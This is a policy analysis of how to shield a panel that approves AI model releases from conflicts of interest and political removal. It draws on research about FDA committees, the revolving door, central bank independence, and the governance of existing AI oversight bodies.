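The largest study of how financial ties relate to panel votes is Pham-Kanter (2014), *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, which covers 15,739 individual votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company seeking approval had odds of voting in its favour 1.49 times those of members with no ties. If an untied member had a 50 per cent chance of voting yes, that would raise the chance to about 60 per cent. Members who sat on an advisory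 board for that company alone had odds 4.97 times those of untied members, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 83 per cent.

According to The Milbank Quarterly's press release *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), committee members with financial ties to both the company whose product was under review and its competitors, or only to competitors, did not vote detectably differently from members with no ties.

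These are correlations. As with arbitrators, a company may have picked people who already favored it, and voting records can't rule that out. Other studies are less clear. According to Pink Sheet, the consumer group Public Citizen analyzed 221 FDA meetings, found only a weak relationship, and concluded that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on members' votes mixed.

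A modest bias is more likely to change the outcome on a release panel that often splits five to four than on a committee whose votes are usually lopsided. The result for members with several ties also may not carry over to AI panels. Rival drug companies want each other's products refused, so ties to both sides could roughly cancel out. AI developers also compete, but they would all like the panel to work quickly and set a lenient standard. A member who consults for four developers might treat them equally and still be too lenient toward the whole industry.

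### A reviewer with shares in a rival

Suppose the undecided ninth member owns $40,000 of shares in a listed company that sells access to a closed model. A competitor applies to publish the weights of a model that is nearly as good. If approval would cut the share price by five per cent, she would lose $2,000, so she has a small financial reason to vote no.

The FDA faced a similar case in January 2025. A committee member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competitors of a company seeking approval for a leg-pain injection. The agency granted a waiver because it needed the member's expertise and because the stock was less than five per cent of the member's investments outside real estate. A published waiver looks defensible for our reviewer too, given that precedent and Pham-Kanter's finding about ties to competitors, if $40,000 is a small part of what she owns.

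If she recuses herself, the application fails, because the other eight members are split four to four and approval takes five votes out of nine seats. That outcome benefits her as a shareholder, even though recusal seems like the more cautious choice. Counting votes against all nine seats is useful when a president empties some of them, but it also gives every recusal the same effect as a vote against release. To avoid this, an alternate chosen in advance would have to vote in her place.

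She could also sell the shares, but the panel should require her to do so before she sees her first application. Once she has read the test results and heard her colleagues, she may know that approval is likely, and selling then would mean trading on confidential information.

Suppose a panel member used to work for a developer and still holds $4 million of its shares, which she can't yet sell. A five per cent fall in the share price would cost her $200,000, which few people could ignore. She would have to step aside whenever the developer or one of its competitors applied. There are so few frontier developers that this could rule her out of nearly every important case, so someone else should have the seat.

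A developer might also try to create a conflict by offering a job to a sceptical member just before the vote. Under federal ethics rules, an official who promptly rejects an unsolicited approach about a job can keep working on the case. A release panel should adopt the same rule so that developers can't exclude members by offering them jobs.

### After service

Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two doctors in Oregon, used personnel records and LinkedIn to try to track the careers of 55 FDA staff who had reviewed blood and cancer drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. The true number may be higher, because they couldn't trace eight people (Mezher 2016, *FDA and the Public Interest*).

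Outside advisers also receive money after they serve. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a count in which 66 of 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on drug approvals received payments from drug companies.

Neither count shows that anyone made a more lenient decision. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, responded to Bien and Prasad by saying that so many people check each approval that one reviewer couldn't easily do a company a favor. He also thought former officials help companies prepare better applications.

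In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked later jobs to individual decisions on just over a million applications to the US patent office. Most inventors apply through law firms, which also hire former patent examiners and pay them much more than the office does. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. The result held when the researchers compared each examiner's own decisions and allowed for each firm's general success, so generous examiners and firms that write good applications don't explain it. Examiners also couldn't pick the easy applications, because the office assigns applications more or less at random within each speciality.

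Tabakovic and Wollmann also tested whether examiners might have favored their later employers simply because they admired them. They looked at firms that never hired the examiner but were in the same postal district as the one that did, and found that the examiner was more lenient to them too, by 6.2 to 11 per cent. Leniency toward the eventual employer was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left for law firms favored firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference. The favored patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21 to 27 per cent less often.

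This evidence is observational, because the later jobs were not assigned at random. But the test results are consistent with one another, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all of them. The same pattern would arise without any corrupt deal if examiners simply avoided annoying people they might want to work for.

There is also good evidence that officials who later take private jobs are not always lenient beforehand. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil accounting cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. About 31 per cent of them left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been the toughest, whereas lawyers currying favour would be expected to secure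 milder outcomes. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than a middling one, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages and a greater chance that the SEC had charged the chief executive personally.

The researchers suggest that these firms were hiring for skill, which lawyers show by winning. This too is a correlation. Better lawyers may both win more and get better offers, although the result held after controlling for law school and experience. deHaan and colleagues also couldn't see the cases that the SEC decided not to bring, where a favor would be easiest to hide. They did find some signs of softer enforcement among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

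On a release panel, both effects could occur in the same person. A member who finds a flaw in a developer's biology tests shows laboratories across the industry that she is worth hiring, which gives her a reason to question the developer rigorously. She has no such reason to refuse a release, because a refusal demonstrates no skill that her questions hadn't already shown, and it may cost the developer billions. She can therefore ask hard questions and still vote yes. For the vote, the patent examiners seem the closer parallel.

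### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period restricts what people may do for some time after leaving a post. The usual American version bars former officials from lobbying their old colleagues but lets them take a new job immediately, so the hope of that job can still influence their decisions in office. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, joined a law firm, he could not appear before the agency for the firm's clients for a year, but he could still advise them behind the scenes, according to the watchdog group POGO.

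Under the European Medicines Agency's stricter rule, former staff must report new jobs for two years, and the agency's director can forbid work related to what they did in their last three years there. A release panel would need a similar rule, but with a fixed ban on working for any developer that had applied during the member's term. A panel director who could decide case by case might give permission only to compliant members.

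AI changes quickly, so a member who spends two years away from frontier models will be less useful to a laboratory afterwards. A two-year ban therefore weakens the temptation to favor a future employer more than it would for a lawyer, but it also deters good applicants. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against reading their results as a case for cooling-off periods, because a ban could keep talented people out of the patent office and remove a reason for examiners to work hard.

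### Finding enough reviewers

Strict rules on past ties and later jobs together can leave few candidates for a panel. Suppose 200 people in a country could assess a frontier model properly, but 120 of them are excluded because they have worked for a developer in the past three years or own shares in one that they won't sell. If half of the remaining 80 refuse to serve because of a two-year ban on jobs with developers, 40 people are left to fill nine seats, serve as alternates and cover cybersecurity, biology and several other subjects. These numbers are invented, but the real pool is probably not large.

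Drug regulation has had this trouble too, even though it draws on a much bigger profession. In *FDA's Use of Advisory Committees* (2024), a 3D Communications survey of current and former FDA committee members, two respondents raised concerns that both seem valid. One recalled being one of the few voting members who knew the clinical subject. The other thought that people from outside the subject should vote as well, because they have no stake in the answer.

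Divestment is the least disruptive remedy when shares are the only problem, because the member can stay on the panel. It doesn't address friendships at a developer or a wish to return to work there. It can also bring a large tax bill. Federal law lets full-time officials postpone the tax when ethics rules force them to sell, but it doesn't extend this to the part-time appointees who fill most advisory committees. Congress could easily extend the deferral to members of a release panel.

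Full-time salaried positions would end consulting and other outside work during the term, a substantial benefit if Pham-Kanter's result for advisory boards reflects influence and not just selection. But the panel would lose professors who want to keep teaching. Governments are also unlikely to match what developers pay. Examiners leave the patent office for better salaries even though the pay gap there is far smaller.

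A paid cooling-off period addresses the later job more directly. With nine seats and six-year terms, an average of 1.5 members finish their terms each year. If a tenth of the members also leave early each year, total departures are about 2.4 a year. Paying each departing member $300,000 a year for two years would cost roughly $1.4 million annually, far less than one decision could be worth to a developer. A member who could earn $900,000 a year at a laboratory would still give up $1.2 million over the two years, so some would refuse to serve. But she could teach or do research in the meantime, and she wouldn't need to look for her next employer while still voting. The cooling-off period should be set by statute, because a private panel might not be able to enforce its members' promises. California, where several of the largest developers are based, voids most contracts that bar people from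 a lawful job.

Experts with ties to developers could also advise without a vote. FDA committees may include a non-voting industry representative who is exempt from the conflict rules, although in April 2025 the agency's commissioner announced that he would remove such members where the law allowed. The FDA can also invite guest speakers who have conflicts, provided they disclose them, but disclosure doesn't make their advice neutral. Gentilini and colleagues found that members of the public with financial ties who spoke at FDA meetings had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favorable testimony. A release panel that took advice from a developer's engineer would need someone without ties to that developer to check it.

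The last option is to appoint people near the end of their careers for one long term. A 63-year-old who plans to retire at 69 has little reason to please a future employer. She might still want a seat on a company's board or well-paid consulting work, so the job ban should cover those too. The bigger difficulty is that few people that age have trained a frontier model, so she would depend on younger colleagues who still have careers to think about.

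## Whether formal protections change how bodies behave

A job ban, a six-year term or a for-cause clause is useful only if it changes how people act. Most research on this covers central banks, because nearly every country has one, their statutes differ, and their inflation figures go back decades. Fewer studies cover regulators, which resemble a release panel more closely.

### Scoring a statute

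Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, built an index that many later ones extend. They coded central bank laws in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989, scoring each of 16 features from 0 (least independent) to 1. Four of the features concern the governor, and their unweighted average makes up 20 per cent of the index. Rules on who makes policy and the bank's stated objectives count for 15 per cent each, and limits on lending to the government make up the remaining 50 per cent.

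The governor's codes can also be used to score a release panel. In one version of the nine-seat panel, the commerce secretary appoints members to four-year terms and can dismiss them at will, and members need permission to hold another government post. In the other, a council drawn from the panel, the executive and Congress appoints members to six-year terms. Nobody can dismiss them over policy, and they may not hold another government post.

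| Feature | Codes | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | More than eight years 1.00; six to eight 0.75; five 0.50; four 0.25; shorter, or as long as the appointer likes, 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Who appoints | The bank's board 1.00; a council of board, executive and legislature 0.75; legislature 0.50; executive collectively 0.25; one or two members of the executive 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
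| Dismissal | No provision 1.00; only for non-policy reasons 0.83; at the board's discretion 0.67; at the legislature's discretion 0.50; unconditionally by the legislature 0.33; at the executive's discretion 0.17; unconditionally by the executive 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Other government posts | Forbidden 1.00; with the executive's permission 0.50; no rule 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.83 |

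The ranking looks right, but the codes for dismissal would mislead an American reader. A law with no dismissal provision gets the top mark, although in the United States the appointing authority can usually dismiss people at will under such a law. If Congress deleted the removal clause from the first panel's statute, the panel's score would rise from 0.19 to 0.44, even though the secretary's power would not change. Deleting the second panel's clause would remove its members' protection but raise the panel's score from 0.83 to 0.88.

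The index also omits much that matters for a panel. It was designed for one governor, so it has no items for staggered terms or a quorum, and it has none for reappointment. It counts only government posts as "other offices", so a member who consults for a developer would still score 1.00. A for-cause clause that the courts would refuse to enforce after *Trump v. Slaughter* would still score 0.83.

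The weights are also a matter of judgment. Cukierman and colleagues chose the ones they found most plausible, though equal weights gave similar results. Hanretty and Koop (2011), in *Measuring Regulators′ Statutory Independence*, instead used data on 175 regulators to estimate how well each item separates strong statutes from weak ones. They found the method of appointment to be a doubtful indicator, which is a reason to doubt the second panel's score of 0.75 for its appointing council.

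### Counting the governors who leave

Because governments might not follow the law in practice, Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. A turnover rate of 0.25 changes a year means governors last four years on average. Elections in most countries are at least four years apart, so at rates above roughly 0.2 to 0.25, a governor tends to leave before the government does. The researchers expected independence to drop seriously above about that level.

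Legal protection and actual tenure can differ widely, as they did in Argentina. The law gave the central bank governor a four-year term, but by custom the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. The average governor lasted about 13 months between 1950 and 1989, yet the country's legal independence score for the 1980s was above the median.

In developing countries, inflation was strongly related to the turnover rate of governors but had no detectable relationship with the legal score. The researchers converted each inflation rate π into D = π/(1 + π) so that a few hyperinflations would not dominate the results. An increase of 1 in the turnover rate went with an increase of 0.28 in D. Changing governors every two years instead of every four raises the turnover rate by 0.25, which corresponds to an increase of about 0.07 in D. If D started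 at 0.10 (11 per cent inflation), it would rise to 0.17 (about 20 per cent inflation).

The most likely explanation is that these laws did little to constrain governments. Many left gaps, which politicians filled, and some governments disregarded even explicit provisions. Legal term length and differences between decades together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in turnover. In industrial countries, where governments seem to follow the law more closely, no country's turnover averaged more than 0.2 over the four decades, so there was little variation to learn from.

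Industrial countries whose central banks scored higher on legal independence had lower inflation, but the limits on lending to the government accounted for that result. Rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal added nothing significant. This is a problem for anyone designing a release panel around tenure, because the provisions that mattered restricted what a government could get from the bank, regardless of who ran it. For open weights, the nearest equivalent is probably a rule about the decision itself, such as a ban on publishing them without seven votes.

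The turnover threshold doesn't transfer well to panels either. On a nine-seat panel with six-year terms, where a tenth of members also leave early each year, about 2.4 members leave annually. That is 0.27 per seat, which is above the threshold even though nobody has interfered. Identifying interference would require knowing why each member left.

### Governors removed since 2000

Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, used news coverage to look for the reasons behind 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. They judged 38 per cent of the changes politically motivated (48 per cent in emerging markets and 13 per cent in advanced economies). Governors who left in politically motivated changes had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 for the others. The 38 per cent includes cases where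 a governor left normally and the government picked a political ally as successor, so it isn't a dismissal rate.

A country's share of politically motivated changes correlated very little with its legal independence score. After the announcement of such a change, short-term interest rates fell, while inflation and expected inflation rose. Growth also rose for a while, which helps explain why a politician might make such a change. The researchers accounted for economic trends before each change, so this is better evidence than a simple comparison of countries, but it depends on how they judged politicians' motives.

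Governments have continued to remove central bank governors since then. Central Banking reported around the turn of 2026 that Algeria had sacked its governor and that Iran had replaced its governor during mass protests. Asia Times reported that Bangladesh's new government later removed its governor, Ahsan Mansur, just as investors were regaining confidence in the economy.

A government that cannot easily dismiss officials can put more effort into choosing whom it appoints. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) examined 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020. They rated each appointee's independence from the government using career and family ties, press coverage and a survey of 262 academic economists. Legal reforms, including those on appointment, terms and dismissal, did not lead to more independent appointees. Where central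 banks also gained the power to set monetary policy themselves, reforms meant to insulate the governor were associated with less independent appointees.

Politicians who lose one means of control make more use of another, which the researchers call a seesaw effect. The effect was weaker in countries under outside constraints, such as those applying to join the European Union or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). On a release panel, a for-cause removal clause and a binding veto would likewise make each seat more valuable to whoever appoints its member. Protecting members from dismissal without also restricting who picks them could therefore make them more secure but less independent.

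### Regulators in Europe and the United States

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, asked whether statutory protection predicts actual independence at 87 regulators in 17 West European countries. The regulators covered competition, financial markets, energy, telecoms, medicines, food safety and the environment. Hanretty and Koop used the careers of 321 chief executives to calculate turnover and "vulnerability", the share of changes in government followed within six months by a new chief executive. They combined the two into a single score for actual independence.

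Formal independence predicted that score only weakly. Agencies one standard deviation higher in formal independence (a typical difference between agencies) scored about 0.2 higher in actual independence, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The rule of law mattered far more. Hanretty and Koop's coefficients imply that improving it by roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom would add around 0.5. Agencies were also more independent where a government needed more parties or institutions to agree before it could act, presumably because punishing a regulator was harder.

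After the 2004 election, Greece's new government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator. Hanretty and Koop calculated that for the regulator to become as independent as its German counterpart, it would need the third-strongest statute in their sample, and Greece would also have to become as law-abiding as Norway.

The result for formal independence is also somewhat fragile. It lost statistical significance, even at the loose 10 per cent level, when the researchers counted replacements within nine or 12 months of a change of government instead of six.

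Another study by Hanretty and Koop gives more support to formal rules. *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making* (2017) compared competition authorities in 30 mostly rich countries and found that those with more formal independence did better work. Competition authorities weigh evidence about individual companies, as a release panel would, so this study may be more relevant than the evidence on inflation.

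In *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, Selin (2015) recorded 50 structural features of 321 US federal agencies. She separated limits on choosing and removing an agency's leaders from limits on political review of its decisions, such as freedom from White House budget review or the right to go to court without the Justice Department. The two don't always go together. The Federal Aviation Administration scores low on the first and high on the second, NASA does the reverse, and the Federal Reserve scores high on both.

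Selin's 2013 working paper compared these scores with a survey in which federal executives rated political influence over their agencies' policies from 0 to 4. Across 86 agencies, executives saw less White House influence where the law limited political review. The predicted rating was 2.5 for an agency with the Federal Reserve's structure and 3.7 for one built like the White House drug policy office. Limits on appointing and removing leaders made no detectable difference in their ratings.

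Tenure rules may still be useful despite these results. Selin points out that a president who has filled an agency with allies has no need to interfere, so its staff may report little influence. The survey also recorded what officials noticed in 2007 and 2008, when presidents mostly respected for-cause protection. Still, her results fit the older finding about lending limits and support the argument in AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* that protection from removal is only one part of independence.

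### Whether the rules cause the independence

All of these studies compare bodies whose rules were not assigned at random. Countries that respect officials' independence may also be the ones that legislate for it, so protection that comes from that respect could be wrongly attributed to the statute.

The bias can also make formal protections look less effective than they are. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi, 2020) lists the main reasons why countries make their central banks independent. One is a federal system with good checks and balances, which would exaggerate the statutes' effect. But countries also do it after years of high inflation or because the IMF insists, and then the strongest laws appear where the problems are worst. Something similar may have happened among Hanretty and Koop's regulators. The plain correlation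 between formal and actual independence was only 0.03, and a clear link appeared only after controlling for other differences between countries, including the rule of law. That would make sense if governments that respect the law less tend to write stronger statutes, perhaps because they need them to reassure investors.

Baumann and colleagues estimated how inflation over ten years would differ between a world where every country had an independent central bank and one where none did. They modeled both why countries adopt independence and what drives inflation, using a method that gives a sound estimate if either model is right. They did not find strong support for the claim that long-lasting independence necessarily lowers inflation. This does not show that independence has no effect, but the result is weaker than the usual case for independent central banks would suggest.

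Turnover can also be a result of bad outcomes as well as a cause. Cukierman and colleagues found that high turnover of central bank governors in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and that high inflation predicted more turnover, probably because governors were blamed for it. The same could happen to a release panel. After a bad approval, the public would want members dismissed, and their replacements would start with less authority to resist the next request.

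The hardest problem with turnover data is that removals are rare where the threat of removal works. A release panel could go ten years without a dismissal because members vote as they think right and the president doesn't dare to remove them, or because they vote as he wishes. The dismissal rate is zero in both cases. Hanretty and Koop checked for this by looking at the 26 chief executives in their data who had served 12 years or more, and found little sign of subservience. That is reassuring about long-serving executives, but it doesn't cover someone who kept quiet for a single five-year term.

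Political pressure can influence a body's decisions without anyone being dismissed. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) describes Binder's study of 118 central banks, which found that political pressure for looser policy was followed by higher inflation. It also cites research on Germany's Bundesbank, which had the highest score for legal independence in the 1992 index. The Bundesbank's interest rates still tended to move after politicians signaled what they wanted, though politicians and bankers may have been reacting to the same economic news. For a release panel, a better test of independence than turnover would be how often members vote against the known wishes of the people who could hurt them.

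Unlike a central bank, a release panel has no numerical target that anyone can check each month. If it refuses a model, nobody learns what the model would have done, and if it approves a dangerous one, the harm may take years to appear or be hard to trace. Investors also punish governments for weakening a central bank. Ioannidou and colleagues found that government bonds rose slightly in the days around the announcement of a more independent governor. Release panels have no such protection from investors, and a developer's shares might well rise on news that a sceptical reviewer had lost her seat.

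### Norms and the price of breaking a rule

Sceptics can fairly argue that political norms matter more than legal protections. Japan's central bank had one of the lowest scores for legal independence among industrial countries in the 1980s, yet inflation averaged 3 per cent because the finance ministry that influenced the bank disliked inflation just as much. Argentina's central bank governors resigned because it was customary, whatever their statute provided. A for-cause removal clause adds little when politicians already think it improper to pressure experts, and politicians who see nothing wrong with doing so will find a way round the clause.

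A rule can be useful even if it can be broken. Cukierman and colleagues begin their paper with a children's story in which Frog and Toad try to stop eating cookies by putting them in a box, tying it with string and setting it on a high shelf. Toad keeps pointing out, correctly, that they can still get at the cookies, but fetching a ladder takes time, and somebody may walk in and see them. A removal clause similarly requires a president to state a reason, gives a court something to enforce, and makes it easier for the president's own allies to object.

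Two cases from 2025 suggest that formal protections can matter. The careful vetting of vaccine advisers rested on custom, and it ended under a new health secretary. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor who could be removed only for cause, kept her seat through the first attempt to dismiss her. The comparison is imperfect because the Fed is also protected by concern about the bond market's reaction and by its special place in the Supreme Court's reasoning.

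Protections deter a removal only if its consequences for the president outweigh the benefits. A president who removes a central bank governor gets somewhat lower interest rates for a while, and the next governor can raise them again. Removing a release reviewer may produce a permanent result from a single vote, so a rule that protects central bank governors might not protect reviewers.

Legislators can change a statute, as Hanretty and Koop point out, but nobody knows a simple way to improve a country's respect for law. A modest effect may be worth having if it takes only a few paragraphs of drafting.

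### Which protections have evidence behind them

Of the formal protections, ending reappointment has the strongest evidence behind it. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights became less inclined to favor their own governments once they could no longer seek another term. Among Hanretty and Koop's examples of politically motivated replacements, by far the largest group were chief executives whom governments had declined to reappoint. Portugal, for instance, did not reappoint the head of its competition authority after he quarrelled with ministers over his aggressive action against former state-owned utilities.

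Limits on political interference with decisions come next. The evidence for them comes from the survey of US agencies and from lending limits at central banks. Both are correlations, but they come from very different institutions.

For-cause protection and longer terms have modest support as parts of a larger set of protections. Hanretty and Koop's measure of formal independence combines them with many other provisions, from budgets to staffing, so it can't show which of them helped. Researchers who looked at rules about leaders separately found little effect. The case for a for-cause clause therefore rests more on what it allows a court to do than on statistics. Staggered terms limit how quickly an appointer can replace a panel's members, and the record of US commissions roughly fits this for periods when presidents let members finish their terms.

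The evidence mostly shows that appointments and the prospect of later jobs put real pressure on decision-makers. Arbitrators in an experiment favored whoever they thought had appointed them, and patent examiners were more generous to their future employers. Neither study tested a remedy, so dividing the seats among several appointers and banning later work for developers are still reasonable guesses.

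The more inventive safeguards, such as requiring a majority of all nine seats, naming an alternate for each member, and delaying charges until after a vote, are supported only by argument. It is easy to calculate how each would affect a president who has four of the five votes he needs, but only by assuming that he and the developer would accept the count.

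## How AI oversight bodies choose and protect their members

The evidence for a ban on reappointment is stronger than for any other tenure rule, but none of the five bodies in the table below has one. They are the European Union's scientific panel on AI, the American and British government institutes that test models, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. None is quite an expert panel that reviews releases. The EU panel comes closest, but it can only issue alerts. OpenAI's committee can stop a release, but its members are directors of the nonprofit that controls the company.

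| Body | Who appoints | Term | How members lose their place | Conflict rules | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Two years, renewable | Dismissal for breaking rules on independence or confidentiality; non-renewal | No job or contract with an AI provider; public declarations of interest | Can send an alert to the EU's AI Office |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department | None fixed for the director | The department can replace the director | Federal ethics law | None of its own |
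| UK AI Security Institute | Civil service recruitment | Ordinary employment | Ordinary employment rules | Civil service rules | None |
| Anthropic's trust | The sitting trustees | One year, renewable without limit | The term lapses unless renewed | No shares in Anthropic | Indirect, through the directors it elects |
| OpenAI's committee | Board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Set by that board | The board can change the committee's membership | The chair can't sit on the company's board | Can halt a release |

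### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Experts apply through a public call, and the Commission, the EU's executive, appoints up to 60. It must appoint one to three people from each member state if suitable candidates apply. These quotas spread the seats across countries but don't ensure a range of opinions about AI risk.

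On June 1, 2026, the Commission announced the panel's first 60 members in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Their two-year terms run together, so all the seats open at once. A Commission normally serves for five years, so each one can choose the entire panel at least twice. It can also keep reappointing the members it likes, since the regulation sets no limit on renewals.

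Short terms help keep the panel's knowledge current. If nobody were reappointed, the average member would have joined one year ago, compared with three years ago on a panel with staggered six-year terms. But a member who wants to stay always needs the Commission's approval within two years.

The grounds for dismissal during a term are fairly narrow. The Commission may dismiss an expert who no longer meets the rules on independence or confidentiality, and the regulation doesn't list her opinions as a ground. However, the independence rules require her to declare any interest that people might reasonably think compromises her, including those of close relatives. An official who wanted to dismiss her could probably find something she forgot to declare, such as a consultancy or a brother's job. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can also dismiss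 her for breaking these rules, and the same office must handle the panel's alerts.

The regulation doesn't provide for a hearing or an outside fact-finder. However, EU law generally gives people a right to be heard before an official decision that harms them, and a dismissed expert could go to the EU's courts. Those courts ruled against Hungary for cutting short its data protection commissioner's term, but the judgment came 27 months after he left, which is longer than the scientific panel's full 24-month term.

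The Commission seldom needs to dismiss a panel member, because it can choose not to assign them any tasks. It picks the experts for each task after consulting the chair. Members are paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so an expert who drafts an alert on her own initiative is not paid for it. The AI Office also helps run the panel's secretariat, which handles conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure.

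A majority of all the panel's members must support an alert, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to evaluate the alert and can close it without acting. To see a developer's documents, the expert leading a task needs support from a third of the members, and the AI Office can still refuse the request as unnecessary or disproportionate. These thresholds are high given that the AI Act requires no approval before a release, so a model can stay on the market if the panel says nothing. The Commission can eventually make a developer withdraw or recall a model, but that would do little good if the model's weights are already public.

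The Commission can also rewrite the panel's terms and dismissal rules, with a committee of member states reviewing the change. It can't drop the requirement that experts be independent of AI developers, because that is in the AI Act itself, which only the European Parliament and the member governments can amend.

The arrangement is defensible, but it protects members much better from developers than from the Commission. A developer would find it hard to win over 30 people whose names and declarations of interest are public. The Commission answers to the Parliament for what it does with an alert, but it might not want to confront an American company during a trade dispute.

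### Government institutes and the UN panel

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute test models themselves. Neither has its own statute, and their staff are ordinary officials who rely on civil service protections. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* noted CAISI's change of name from the AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department made that change in 2025 without needing Congress or having to remove any scientists. A few months earlier, the British government had changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name and narrowed the institute's work, also without having to remove any scientists.

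The two institutes differ somewhat in who can choose their staff. Since 2010, British law has required departments to recruit civil servants on merit after open competition, which makes it hard for a minister to install allies as testers. The Commerce Department can replace CAISI's director at any time, and it removed Collin Burns after four days in the job. Career staff below the director are harder to dismiss, but they don't decide which models to test or which findings to publish.

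Neither institute can stop a release, but developers have reason to care about CAISI's findings because it belongs to the department that put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has more protection from any single government. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025, with 40 members who serve three-year terms. The secretary-general proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first 40 members, although the United States voted against them.

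A president who wanted a friendlier UN panel would have to persuade the secretary-general and a majority of the world's governments. But the panel only writes reports, which its mandate requires to be "non-prescriptive". Governments probably accepted such an open selection process partly because the panel can't block anything. If it could veto a release, the larger powers would surely have fought harder over the seats. Similarly, research on central banks found that governments chose less independent governors once the bank had more power.

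### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Before Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, its *Form S-1* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, described a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and that a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the other three.

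Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, a method called co-optation. They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance, but the committee can't veto their choice. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee because the trust controls the board. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, which is therefore not entirely independent of management.

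Still, this gives the company much less influence than Meta has over the Oversight Board's trustees, whom Meta appoints.

A trustee's term lasts one year, with no limit on renewals. Ben Bernanke, who joined in July 2026, used to chair the Federal Reserve, where a full term as governor lasts 14 years. The trustees choose their own members, so a trustee's renewal depends mostly on her colleagues. It would be a serious weakness if Anthropic's executives controlled renewals. Even under the current arrangement, three trustees who agree with one another could gradually remove the others by not renewing their terms, without accusing them of anything.

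Trustees have left the trust quickly. Of the five trustees Anthropic announced in 2023, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving in October 2026. Including one later trustee, at least five people left the five-seat trust in about three years. That turnover, a third of the seats per year, is well above the level that researchers treat as a warning sign at central banks. But the known reasons for leaving look ordinary. For example, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, went to work for the government's AI Safety Institute.

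Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left Anthropic's trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he did the company any favors as a trustee, and his knowledge of law and international affairs is enough to explain the offer. But trustees, who are barred from owning shares while they serve, can now see that a senior job at the company is possible afterwards. A required cooling-off period before trustees could join the company would have prevented the move.

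### Who can overrule the trust

For three years, outsiders couldn't tell how secure Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was. Under the original design, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that, with the details unpublished, Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. That complaint was fair and remained so in October 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found nothing in the company's charter that let stockholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which outsiders could not read.

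The October filing changed this. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees get a special class of stock that carries votes only on certain matters. Outside investors have much less power than the size of their investment would suggest. Amazon and Google own about 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, according to Zinner, but their shares carry no general vote.

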